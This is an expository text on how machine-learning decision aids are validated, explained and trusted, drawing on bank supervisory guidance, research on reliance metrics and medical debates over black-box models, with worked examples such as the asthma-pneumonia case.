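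The data are interim and come from one county, and an error rate gives equal weight to a needless demand for bail and a violent crime. A court that considered one of those outcomes much worse might read the results differently. The finding isn't unusual, though. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

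### What American bank supervisors expect

Banks have had formal guidance on validating models for longer than most hospitals. Since 2011 the main American document had been a supervisory letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It defines validation as evaluating whether a model performs as expected, including how reliable it is and where its limits lie, and divides the work into three parts:

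- To assess conceptual soundness, reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data.
- For outcomes analysis, they compare its outputs with what actually happened, for example predicted and actual defaults on loans.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as customers, products and markets change.

Validation should generally come before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, the guidance recommends limits on its use or closer monitoring in the meantime. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed. Banks also need to validate models they buy from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

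Explanation has a modest place in this scheme, as one piece of evidence within a validation. Where reviewers can't easily evaluate the theory behind a model, the Federal Reserve suggests measures of interpretability, or comparison with other models, as a more practical way to judge the model's soundness. Outcomes analysis is closer to external validation than to an impact study, because it compares a model's outputs with actual outcomes. An impact study would compare a loan officer's decisions with and without the model.

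The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. It states that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that a loan officer consults for a predicted chance of default, but not a language model that she asks whether to approve the loan. The bank must work out suitable controls for the language model on its own. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the supervisor of national banks, announced that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

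### Testing the explanations themselves

Before evaluators treat interpretability measures as evidence about a model, they also need to validate the methods that produce them. They rarely have a correct explanation to compare against, but they can still run sanity checks like that of Adebayo and colleagues, in which a heat map should change when the classifier's learned weights are replaced with random ones.

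Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, extend this idea into a set of robustness criteria. Let $z$ be a case together with the model's output for it, and $E(z)$ the explanation that a method gives. Let $d'$ measure how far apart two cases are, and $d$ how far apart two explanations are. A method should be stable, giving similar explanations for similar cases:

$$d'(z_1,z_2)<\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(E(z_1),E(z_2)\big)<\delta.$$

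It should also be sensitive, giving different explanations for different cases:

$$d'(z_1,z_2)>\varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(E(z_1),E(z_2)\big)>\delta'.$$

Schuster and Boge allow exceptions to sensitivity, since two very different patients may both need a biopsy for the same reason, a large, ragged spot. The same requirements apply to whole models. A method that draws nearly the same map for a trained network and an untrained one fails the sanity check because it isn't sensitive to the model.

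Researchers should compare several methods with the same goal only after each method has passed these tests. The methods should agree about the same case, and they shouldn't give matching explanations for cases that clearly differ.

Popular explanation methods have failed in several ways. In one experiment, researchers shifted all the input values by a constant. The network's predictions stayed the same, but several kinds of heat map gave incorrect results. Rudin has shown nearly identical heat maps for two completely different predictions about the same picture. In some studies, LIME and SHAP rarely agreed with each other.

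Failing the criteria is good evidence against a method, but passing them is weaker evidence for it, because a method can be consistently wrong and two methods can share a mistake. LIME and SHAP both typically rely on altered inputs, so an altered scan that resembles no real patient could mislead both in the same way. Someone also has to choose the distances and tolerances, and it isn't obvious how far apart two heat maps must be to count as different. Schuster and Boge ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how closely robustness corresponds to correctness.

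They suggest testing explanation methods on benchmarks for which the correct explanation is known. A developer could make one by training a copy of the biopsy model on scans in which a small printed mark always accompanies cancer. If removing the mark changes the model's output, a method that leaves the mark out of its explanation has failed. A printed mark is easy to find, so the developer should repeat the test with something fainter, such as the texture that one make of scanner leaves in an image.

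## What it means to trust a machine's advice

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean how people regard a machine, what they do with its advice, or how much they should rely on it. These do not always match. A hospital's clinicians may ignore advice from a biopsy model that has good test results and a sound method of explaining its output, or follow a model that nobody has tested.

### An attitude, a behaviour and a property

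*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. A clinician trusts the biopsy model if she is willing to depend on it even though an error could harm her patient. Trust isn't involved if nothing is at stake or she already knows the answer. Reliance is the behaviour of following the model's advice, whether or not she trusts it. Trustworthiness is a property of the model, and means that it deserves trust for a stated task.

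Lee and See describe a chain from beliefs about a machine to an attitude, then an intention, then an action. Trust is the attitude, and other things affect the later steps. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Or she may trust it fairly well but have more confidence in herself.

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the other two. Suppose a model misses half the cancers on a hospital's scans. A clinician who saw an impressive sales demonstration trusts the model but never uses it because it loads too slowly. A junior doctor knows the model is weak but relies on it anyway because he has sixty scans to get through. In another hospital, the doctors are suspicious of an excellent model and never open it, so the model is trustworthy but neither trusted nor relied on.

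Milder versions of these cases are common. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, say that many software developers use AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. In a cross-cultural experiment on moral advice, described in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), participants said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either.

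### Trust to do what?

Trusting a model means trusting it to do something in particular. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, analyse trust in AI as the belief that a model will meet a "contract", together with a willingness to accept the risk that it won't. A contract is any expectation about the model's behaviour in a given context, such as that its stated risks are well calibrated for patients at a particular hospital, or that it is as accurate for women as for men. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of meeting it, so the same model can be trustworthy for one contract and not for another.

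Their example is a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no question but can still help someone who knows when it tends to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is right for 45 of 50 patients scanned on new machines and for 5 of 50 scanned on old ones. A clinician who knows this can follow the advice for the first group, do the opposite for the second, and be right for 90 of the 100 patients. The model's overall accuracy hasn't changed, but she now knows what she can trust it to do. An explanation that revealed this pattern would therefore be valuable, as would a test that reported results separately for each type of scanner.

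Problems arise when the developer and the user assume different contracts. The developer of the biopsy model may have promised only that it ranks patients well, while the clinician reads 0.30 as a real probability. Jacovi and colleagues therefore want developers to state which contracts their models can fulfil.

In their terms, trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. A well-funded company may produce both an accurate model and an elegant screen. If a clinician trusts the model because of the screen, her trust is unwarranted even though the model is good, because she would trust it just as much if it were bad. To test for this, researchers could measure people's trust, make the model worse (or better), let people use it again and then remeasure their trust. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

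Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. It is intrinsic if the user understands the model's real reasoning and that reasoning matches her idea of good reasoning. It is extrinsic if it comes from the model's record or from tests, much as patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Explanation is the obvious way to build intrinsic trust, and validation is the obvious way to build extrinsic trust. But a patient who can't read a scan can't gain intrinsic trust in even the simplest model, because he has nothing to compare its reasoning with. Extrinsic trust is warranted only to the extent that the test behind it is good.

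The causal definition needs to account for time, because trust based on validation stays warranted only as long as someone keeps checking the model. A clinician who trusts the biopsy model because of a careful study at her hospital seems to have warranted trust, since a worse model would have done worse in the study. But if the hospital replaces its scanners a year later and nobody repeats the test, the model's performance could decline without affecting her trust.

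Baltes and colleagues explain that philosophers call trust justified if it rests on good evidence and well-grounded if it matches what the trusted party can do. A clinician who trusts a bad model because of a convincing but forged test report has justified trust that isn't well-grounded. One who trusts a good model on a hunch has trust that is well-grounded only by luck.

### The objection about motives

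Many philosophers would reply that nobody can trust a biopsy model, whatever its record. Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in 1986. People rely on a stool, but they don't feel betrayed if it breaks, because they never thought it had intentions towards them. On accounts like hers, people can trust only something that can have good will or honour a commitment, and a model can do neither. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called the term "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and complained that companies would use it for ethics washing.

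One reply is that people treat AI as something they can trust. Everett and colleagues cite a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is a reason for psychologists to study such trust, but the philosophers can still say that the participants were confused.

A clinician can decide whether to follow a model's advice without settling whether the model has motives. She wants to know whether following it is likely to serve her patient, and good results on similar patients are evidence that it is. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) makes a similar argument. It calls trust in AI a contested construct and justifies accepting an output by the reliability of the process that produced it, including the past performance of the person and the machine together. Anyone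 who wants to reserve "trust" for people can substitute "willingness to rely under risk" throughout. The questions about explanation and validation stay the same, so reliance on tested performance is enough for this debate.

The objection still matters somewhat in practice. Good will between colleagues is useful partly because it helps in situations that nobody foresaw. For example, a radiologist who cares about the patient will usually admit when she can't interpret a scan. A model will produce a number even for a scan unlike any in its training data, unless someone has built in a check. Its test results support relying on it for the kinds of cases in the test, but much less for other kinds.

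The people who develop and sell a model do have motives, and a vendor that hides a bad result can betray a hospital in Baier's full sense. Jacovi and colleagues class trust in a model that rests on trust in its developer as trust between people. A hospital has to judge the developer separately from the model, and the phrase "trustworthy AI" makes that easy to forget.

### Following good advice and resisting bad

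Even when a machine deserves trust, following all of its advice is rarely best. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives one common definition of appropriate reliance, which is following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, but adds that the literature hasn't defined the term well. One difficulty is that this definition depends on results, and a sensible decision can still turn out badly. It is therefore better suited to describing someone's record over many cases than to judging a single decision.

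To measure such a record, Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two separate dimensions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments and set out the resulting rates. The person answers alone, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Write 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in the order first answer, advice, final answer, so that $N_{011}$ is the number of cases in which someone was first wrong and switched to correct advice. Then

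$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{N_{011}}{N_{010}+N_{011}},\qquad \text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{N_{101}}{N_{100}+N_{101}}.$$

One rate measures how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to correct advice, and another measures how often people whose first answer was right resist wrong advice. Both rates leave out cases in which the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. When a person already agrees with the machine, her final answer can't show whether she would have recognised good advice.

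An invented example shows why two rates are needed. Anna, Ben and Clara judge the same 100 cases, each of which has two possible answers. The machine's advice is right in 75 cases. Working alone, each person would be right in 65 cases, made up of 45 of the 75 where the advice is right and 20 of the 25 where it is wrong. All three keep their own answer whenever the advice agrees with it.

| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
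|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed | 75 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 60 of 75 |
| Bad advice rejected | 0 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Final answers that are right | 75 | 80 | 75 |
| Final answers that match the advice | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Relative AI reliance | 30 of 30 (100%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 0 of 20 (0%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

Anna and Clara have the same accuracy, but Anna adds nothing to the machine, while Clara can tell good advice from bad to some extent. If she had followed 70 pieces of advice chosen at random, she would have been right far less often. For a share $r$ of advice followed at random, expected accuracy is

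$$0.75r + 0.25(1-r) = 0.25+0.5r,$$

which is 60 per cent for $r=0.7$. Clara's judgement about which advice to follow is worth the other 15 correct answers. Ben's is worth 12.5, since random following at his rate would give 67.5.

As with the fake hotel reviews, blindly following advice raises accuracy, and by this formula it does so whenever the advice is right more than half the time. Schoeffer and colleagues add in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that two changes to a system can raise accuracy equally even if one makes people follow more advice and the other makes them follow less.

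A single figure for reliance therefore doesn't show whether people followed the right advice. Anna has the highest share of answers that match the advice, and Clara has the lowest. This share also includes answers people had already chosen before seeing the advice. Of Clara's 70 matches, 50 were answers she had already given, and she changed her mind only 20 times. Accuracy distinguishes Ben from the others but not Anna from Clara.

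The difference matters more when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the machine's 25 mistakes are all missed cancers, and rejecting good advice always leads to a needless biopsy. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, and each needless biopsy counts as one unit of harm, Anna's errors add up to 225 units, Ben's to 140 and Clara's to 105. Clara then does the least harm, although Ben is right more often.

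Error recovery is the share of all wrong advice that a person rejects in favour of the right answer. It differs slightly from relative self-reliance because it also counts cases in which the person and the machine made the same mistake. Clara had five such cases, so her error recovery is 15 of 25, or 60 per cent.

Real experiments show the same trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent compared with no explanation. The range is wide, but the results suggest that examples made people more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Combined scores can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations improved overall appropriate reliance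 by 2 to 4 percentage points without making people any better at rejecting wrong advice.

To calculate these rates, researchers need each person's answer from before they saw the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review collected one. Asking for that answer may itself change the rates, because people who commit to an answer first tend to over-rely on the advice less. Clinicians who see the advice on the screen from the start could therefore over-rely on it more than the experiments suggest. The participants in 20 of the experiments were also lay people or online workers, who may have little experience of the task and little at stake.

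### What questionnaires record

Many researchers measure trust by asking people how much they trust a machine, which is easy to do. Participants typically rate their agreement with statements about the system. As Tim Miller argued in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, these ratings record only what people perceive. A higher average rating is desirable only if the model is trustworthy.

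Everett and colleagues note that many trust scales ask both whether people trust a system and whether they think it is reliable. These judgments can differ, since a clinician could call the biopsy model reliable and still be unwilling to risk a patient's health on it.

Many experiments also involve no risk. Jacovi and colleagues examined seven language tasks that researchers commonly use to study explanations. They judged that trust was a meaningful question in only two or three, because the others were too easy for people to need help or had no harmful consequences. Someone who says she trusts a program to judge a film review risks nothing if the program is wrong, so her answer is weak evidence of trust.

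Ratings are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more willingness to rely on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. But the ratings accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the advice. This measure of behaviour is agreement with the advice, on which Anna scores higher than Ben.

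Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people who had scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, while people who had scored low caught 18.7 per cent. They suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

In one test that Miller describes, participants get to know two systems, one of which the researchers have secretly made worse, for example by adding random noise. They then choose which system will do each task, without seeing its answer, and must lose something if they choose badly. If an explanation helps, people who receive it should choose the better system more often than people who don't. Miller would keep the questionnaire alongside this test, because a hospital would want to know if its staff were following a system they said they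 distrusted.

### Why more trust is the wrong goal

Designers have commercial reasons to want people to trust their systems. Baltes and colleagues criticise research on AI programming assistants, some of it by employees of companies that sell them, for equating trust with a high rate of accepted suggestions. By that standard, the random heat maps would count as a success, because they made people follow a fake-review detector more often.

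Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, point out that raising trust addresses only one of two problems. It can help with disuse, when people reject a machine they should rely on, as in the paper mills, but not with overtrust, when people rely on a machine that is wrong. Lee and See give an example of overtrust from the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene.

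Neither more trust nor less would help by itself. If a designer persuaded Ben to follow all the advice, his score would fall from 80 to 75. If a warning made Anna reject one piece of advice in five at random, her score would fall from 75 to 65. Anna needs a way to recognise when the machine is likely to be wrong.

Visser and colleagues propose treating distrust as a separate attitude, not just a lack of trust. A clinician could then have high trust and high distrust in the biopsy model, using it every day while watching closely for its known faults. They concede that researchers have done little to test this idea. Lee and See describe much the same clinician with one concept, specificity, meaning how closely trust follows a machine's ability at a particular function or moment. Her trust in the model would be high for images from new scanners and low for images from old ones.

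In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared an AI fact-checker with people working unaided on 1,918 sentences from AI-generated answers. The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, and the majority verdict of the human raters on 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the people 71.3 per cent. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. A designer who saw only the overall figures for the AI and the people might try to make people trust the AI more, but if they trusted it enough to adopt its answers on those 280 sentences, that gain would disappear.

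## Is validation enough without explanation?

The researchers who compared the fact-checker with human raters found out when to use its answers by counting correct verdicts, without needing to know why the AI had reached any of them. Writers, mainly those who write about medicine, disagree about whether this kind of evidence is enough to justify acting on a machine's advice.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the two main positions. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using a black-box system's output if the system has met the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, she is justified only if someone offers her a post hoc explanation that lets her understand why the system produced that output. With $V$ for a validated system, $E$ for an explained output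 and $J$ for justified use, the two views are

$$V \Rightarrow J \;\;\text{(Validation View)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad J \Rightarrow E \;\;\text{(Explanation View)}.$$

Some validated black boxes have no explanation, so it can't be true both that validation is enough to justify trust and that a post hoc explanation is necessary. Both views could be wrong, if validation is sometimes not enough and something other than a post hoc explanation can provide what is missing.

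### The case for validation alone

The argument for the Validation View has three premises.

1. Post hoc explanations are poor guides to single cases.
2. Medicine already uses treatments that nobody can fully explain, because trials have shown that they work.
3. A model's advice should have to meet the same standard as those treatments.

Its supporters conclude that trust should rest on validation and impact studies, and that explanations are optional.

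Ghassemi and colleagues base the first premise largely on the interpretability gap, which leaves clinicians to guess what the model used in the highlighted part of a scan. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) adds that people find it hard not to read an explanation as a statement about causes. They may then trust a model because its explanation matches their beliefs, or reject a good one because its explanation conflicts with what they know.

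A simulation in *Explainable AI in healthcare* shows how a good model could be rejected in this way. The researchers invented a population and set the causes of kidney disease in it. Smoking raised blood pressure, which raised the risk. Age and diabetes also raised the risk, and diabetes led doctors to prescribe insulin, which had no effect on the kidneys. They trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, without data on who had diabetes, and tested it on 100,000 more. The model was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.80.

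The SHAP scores still looked wrong. Insulin ranked as the most important feature and smoking as the least, and older age lowered the predicted risk. These results came from the data, not from a fault in the model. Insulin stood in for the missing diagnosis of diabetes, and blood pressure already provided most of the information that smoking could add. Age lowered the predicted risk because the data covered only hospital patients. Older people are admitted for many reasons, so a young patient was more likely than an old one to have kidney disease. A clinician who knew that kidney disease becomes more common with age might have rejected a model that worked, and one who thought the score meant that insulin causes kidney disease might have stopped a patient's insulin.

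For the second premise, Ghassemi and colleagues use the example of paracetamol (acetaminophen). Scientists still disagree about how it relieves pain, but many randomised trials have shown that it is safe and effective. In 2019, the philosopher Alex London argued more broadly that medicine knows so little about underlying causes that doctors have often had effective treatments well before anyone understood why they worked. Sailors, for example, ate citrus fruit to avoid scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamin C. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) discuss London's argument at length in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*.

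Medical explanations can also be plausible and wrong. Dopamine makes the kidneys produce more urine, so doctors used to give it to protect patients from kidney injury. Pierce and colleagues report that randomised trials then linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths, and doctors abandoned the practice. Insisting on a mechanism would therefore have led doctors to choose a drug that they would have rejected if they had insisted on trials.

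Paracetamol was accepted on the basis of trials that measured what happens to people who take it, whereas most models in use have not even been externally validated. Anyone who takes the comparison seriously should therefore want far fewer black-box models in hospitals than there are now.

### Tablets and X-ray machines

One criticism of the comparison with drugs comes from Carissa Véliz and colleagues, whom Pierce and colleagues quote. They observe that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Retraining can change a model in ways that nobody foresees. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, explain that learning algorithms are highly sensitive to tiny changes in their training data, even to the order of the examples. An updated model is therefore more like a new drug than a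 new batch of the old one.

This is a good reason to validate a model again after every update, but it doesn't show that anyone needs an explanation. A hospital could also refuse updates, though the frozen model would still be used on new patients and with new scanners. Antibiotics have the same problem. Their chemistry stays the same while bacteria become resistant to them, and hospitals respond by monitoring resistance.

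Véliz and colleagues also note that how aspirin works is a fact of nature, whereas how an algorithm works depends on the people who build it. This difference seems more important, because nobody could have chosen a simpler mechanism for aspirin, but a developer can often choose a simpler model. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when a readable model performs equally well. A supporter of validation has no obvious reason to object, because the patient gives up nothing.

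Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, compare medical AI with X-ray machines rather than tablets. Anyone can swallow a tablet, but only trained staff may operate an X-ray machine, and they have to know something about how it works so that they can control its failures. The comparison supports teaching clinicians how a model tends to fail more than it supports explaining every output, since radiographers learn about the machine in general and don't receive an explanation of each image.

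AI advice also differs from a drug because it works only through someone who decides whether to follow it, whereas a tablet's effect, once swallowed, doesn't depend on the doctor's opinion of it. The clinician using the biopsy model is supposed to notice when it is wrong, and a trial showing that it is usually right does little to help her do that. The comparison with drugs therefore suits a machine that acts alone better than one that advises. Experiments would have to test separately whether explanations help her spot the errors.

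### From the group to the patient

Validation describes how a system performs across a group of patients. An output of 0.30 may be well calibrated for the group, but each man in it either has cancer or doesn't. In *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions*, a set of slides for a talk, Steyerberg (2026) asks whether a figure such as a 10 per cent risk can be trusted on average, and then whether it can be trusted for an individual patient. Pierce and colleagues make the same distinction, arguing that accuracy justifies using a system across a group of patients but can't reveal where the system has gone wrong with one of them.

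An explanation is about a single case, but it can fill this gap only by placing the patient in a smaller group. Suppose a hospital reviews 1,000 pieces of advice from the biopsy model, 900 of which were right, and sorts them by what the heat map highlighted.

| Heat map mainly highlights | Pieces of advice | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spot | 950 | 880 | 93% |
| Something outside the lung | 50 | 20 | 40% |
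| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

In this invented example, a clinician who sees colour outside the lung has an excellent reason to doubt the advice, because somebody counted how often such advice was right. That count is itself validation, in this case of the explanation as a warning sign. Without it, she would have only her own sense that a sound model should use the spot. That hunch may be reasonable, but the kidney simulation shows how a reasonable hunch about an explanation can be wrong.

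Before applying a figure for a group to a patient, a clinician also has to know what the model is predicting. Pierce and colleagues call this semantic transparency. They cite a review of models that predict acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function, which found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most of the models supposedly used the same international standard, but many left out urine output, the standard's most informative criterion. Even "patient weight" could mean a measured weight, an estimate or an ideal weight for someone of that age and sex. A doctor who doesn't know how a model defines kidney injury can't tell what to do about its alert, however well the model has scored. She could be given that definition without any explanation of the output.

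Pierce and colleagues conclude that accuracy is usually enough for treating today's patient, since a doctor in a busy intensive care unit couldn't work if she had to understand every mechanism first. They think researchers should still look for causes, because a model that relies only on associations can fail when circumstances change, and because future patients will benefit from better models. This is a sensible compromise, but the explanations researchers would be looking for are different from the kind in the Explanation View. The causes of kidney injury are facts about patients, and knowing them may not explain why the model flagged a particular patient.

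### Asthma and pneumonia

The best argument for looking inside a model is that it can expose faults that ordinary tests miss. *Clinical applications of machine learning algorithms* (Watson, Krutzinna and colleagues, 2019) recounts the best-known case. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model, trained on the same data and written as readable rules, included the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

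The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept many of them alive. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, it would have taken that care away from people who badly needed it. The researchers suspected that the network had learned the same pattern, and they decided not to use the network on patients.

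A test on new patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those patients would have received intensive care too. An impact study would have revealed it eventually, but only by sending people with asthma home and recording what happened to them. Reading the rule revealed it without putting any patients at risk.

Defenders of validation can fairly reply that the models correctly predicted deaths under the usual care, but nobody had validated them for choosing who should receive less care. The hospital in the earlier example that withheld radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours made the same mistake. On this account, the case shows that validation must match the intended use. But somebody still has to notice when it doesn't, and here people noticed by reading the model.

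The case gives only limited support to the Explanation View. The warning came from a readable model, not from a post hoc explanation of the network. It also worked because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In the kidney simulation, the same kind of surprise would have been a false alarm. A clash between an explanation and medical knowledge doesn't by itself settle whether the model is faulty, so the useful response is to ask how the patients came to be in the data and what treatment they received.

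Tests can expose shortcuts too. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays very well until researchers tried it at other sites, where its performance collapsed. It had been relying on signs of which X-ray machine took the picture, and one of the machines stood in an intensive care unit full of high-risk patients. External validation caught this shortcut because it failed when the machines changed. The same test would probably have missed the asthma shortcut, because other hospitals also treat asthma patients with extra care. Tests at new sites are good at finding local shortcuts, so reading the model is most valuable for finding those that hold everywhere until someone acts on them.

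Cinà and colleagues argue that developers don't have to choose between explaining a model and testing it. They think thorough evaluation should be the default, and that explanation can make it cheaper. Trials are slow and expensive, and they often recruit patients who differ from those in ordinary practice. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something implausible, a developer can drop the model before a trial begins. They concede that images are a hard case, because a single pixel means nothing. But a feature in a patient's record, such as blood glucose, has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it should matter.

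Most explanation methods try to mimic a black box in simpler terms. In *The AI/ML Wars*, the philosopher Mayo (2022) would prefer methods that probe it, by testing its assumptions and giving people grounds to contest its decisions. Such a method has to be good at finding faults when they exist, even if it doesn't describe the whole model correctly. Researchers can measure how well it finds faults by planting some.

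### A recommendation to remove both breasts

Holm's main argument against the Validation View starts from shared decision-making, the ideal that a clinician and a patient deliberate together using the best available evidence and the patient's own values. The argument doesn't depend on whether explanations help people find errors. Holm borrows an example from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. It recommends removing both breasts and lists the expected side effects. Her clinician can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives.

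Holm's reasoning can be set out like this:

1. In a shared decision, the patient is entitled to the information she needs to deliberate about her options.
2. To deliberate about a drastic recommendation, she needs to know why it is better than the alternatives.
3. Evidence that the system is accurate doesn't tell her that.

So validation is not sufficient for decisions of this kind. Holm limits the conclusion to such decisions and accepts that a clinician may sometimes be justified in deferring to a system simply because it is accurate. Holm adds that clinicians are responsible for the evidence they present to patients, so they must be able to understand and defend it.

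Most people would share the intuition. A woman who was told only that "the computer is usually right" would have good reason to feel that nobody had consulted her. But that conversation lacks several things, and an explanation of the output would supply only some of them.

She doesn't know how her prospects differ between the options. If the system estimated that 92 in 100 women like her would be alive ten years after having both breasts removed, and 91 after having one removed, she could weigh the difference for herself. Those figures come from validation, provided the studies behind them really compared the treatments.

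She also doesn't know whose values produced the ranking. To rank one operation above another, the system must weigh survival against keeping a breast, and she might weigh them differently. Holm similarly argues that a decision about what to do always includes premises about what matters to this patient, which accuracy alone cannot provide. Feature scores would not reveal the system's weights either.

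That leaves the medical reason. Perhaps she carries a gene variant that makes cancer in the other breast likely. An explanation of the output could help here by showing that the variant led to the recommendation, but it would still be a description of the model, which may not reflect actual causes. She wants to know why the operation would be good for her, and her surgeon might be able to answer that from medical knowledge without consulting the model.

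The example therefore refutes the Validation View as Holm states it, at least for anyone who accepts the first premise. It supports the Explanation View less strongly, because the patient is owed reasons for the treatment, and a post hoc explanation gives reasons for the AI's output.

Some people reply that doctors are black boxes too, since they often make up reasons for their decisions afterwards. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* accepts that comparison but points out that a patient can talk with a doctor and probe the parts of the decision that matter to her. Language models can now hold such a conversation too, but a difference remains because the reasons they give can leave out whatever changed their answer.

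### Facts, values and what could settle them

The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments because some of their premises are predictions about what will happen and others are claims about what people are owed. More experiments could settle the predictions, but not what people are owed.

| Premise | Kind | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Post hoc explanations mislead clinicians about single cases | Empirical | Experiments in which researchers know when the model is wrong |
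| A validated model keeps working after updates or in new places | Empirical | Monitoring and repeated validation |
| Explanations expose faults that tests miss | Empirical | Planting faults and seeing which method finds them |
| A system that improves outcomes needs no further justification | Moral | What patients are owed besides good results |
| Patients are entitled to reasons they can weigh | Moral | The value of making one's own decisions |
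| Explaining the output gives patients those reasons | Both | First what counts as a good reason, then whether patients receive it |

The third premise in the argument for validation, that a model's advice should meet the same standard as a drug, is one of its moral premises. Doctors prescribe paracetamol without understanding how it works, but deciding that the same is acceptable for advice about removing a breast requires a further judgement. Cinà and colleagues add that medicine's tolerance of unexplained treatments may be a problem rather than a precedent.

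In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) similarly divides the arguments into those about outcomes and those about fair procedure. Buijsman thinks that critics of explanation have been too quick to assume that the arguments about outcomes support their side. An accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because people don't always follow correct advice. Mistakes are also harder to correct if nobody can say how they arose. A patient may agree with every fact in the record and still think that the reasoning from those facts was wrong, but she can't challenge that reasoning if she is given only error rates.

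Buijsman concedes, however, that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions, the argument from outcomes favours using it. An impact study could show such an improvement. Only the arguments about procedure would then remain, and an impact study couldn't resolve those.

### Explaining the decision and not the model

Buijsman proposes that the final decision must be explainable, even if the model is not. People can then use an opaque system in a serious decision as long as someone can justify the result without referring to the system. This usually means using the system for a different task. Buijsman argues that problems arise when the output has the same content as the decision, because the person is then left only to approve it.

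One of Buijsman's examples is a sepsis system that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty, but doesn't estimate whether the patient has sepsis. The doctors order the tests, interpret them as they always have, and use the results to explain the diagnosis. Another example is a health insurer that automatically pays any claim its system scores highly enough. An employee decides the rest without seeing any advice. Customers rarely demand a reason when their claims succeed, and anyone whose claim fails can get one from the employee who decided it.

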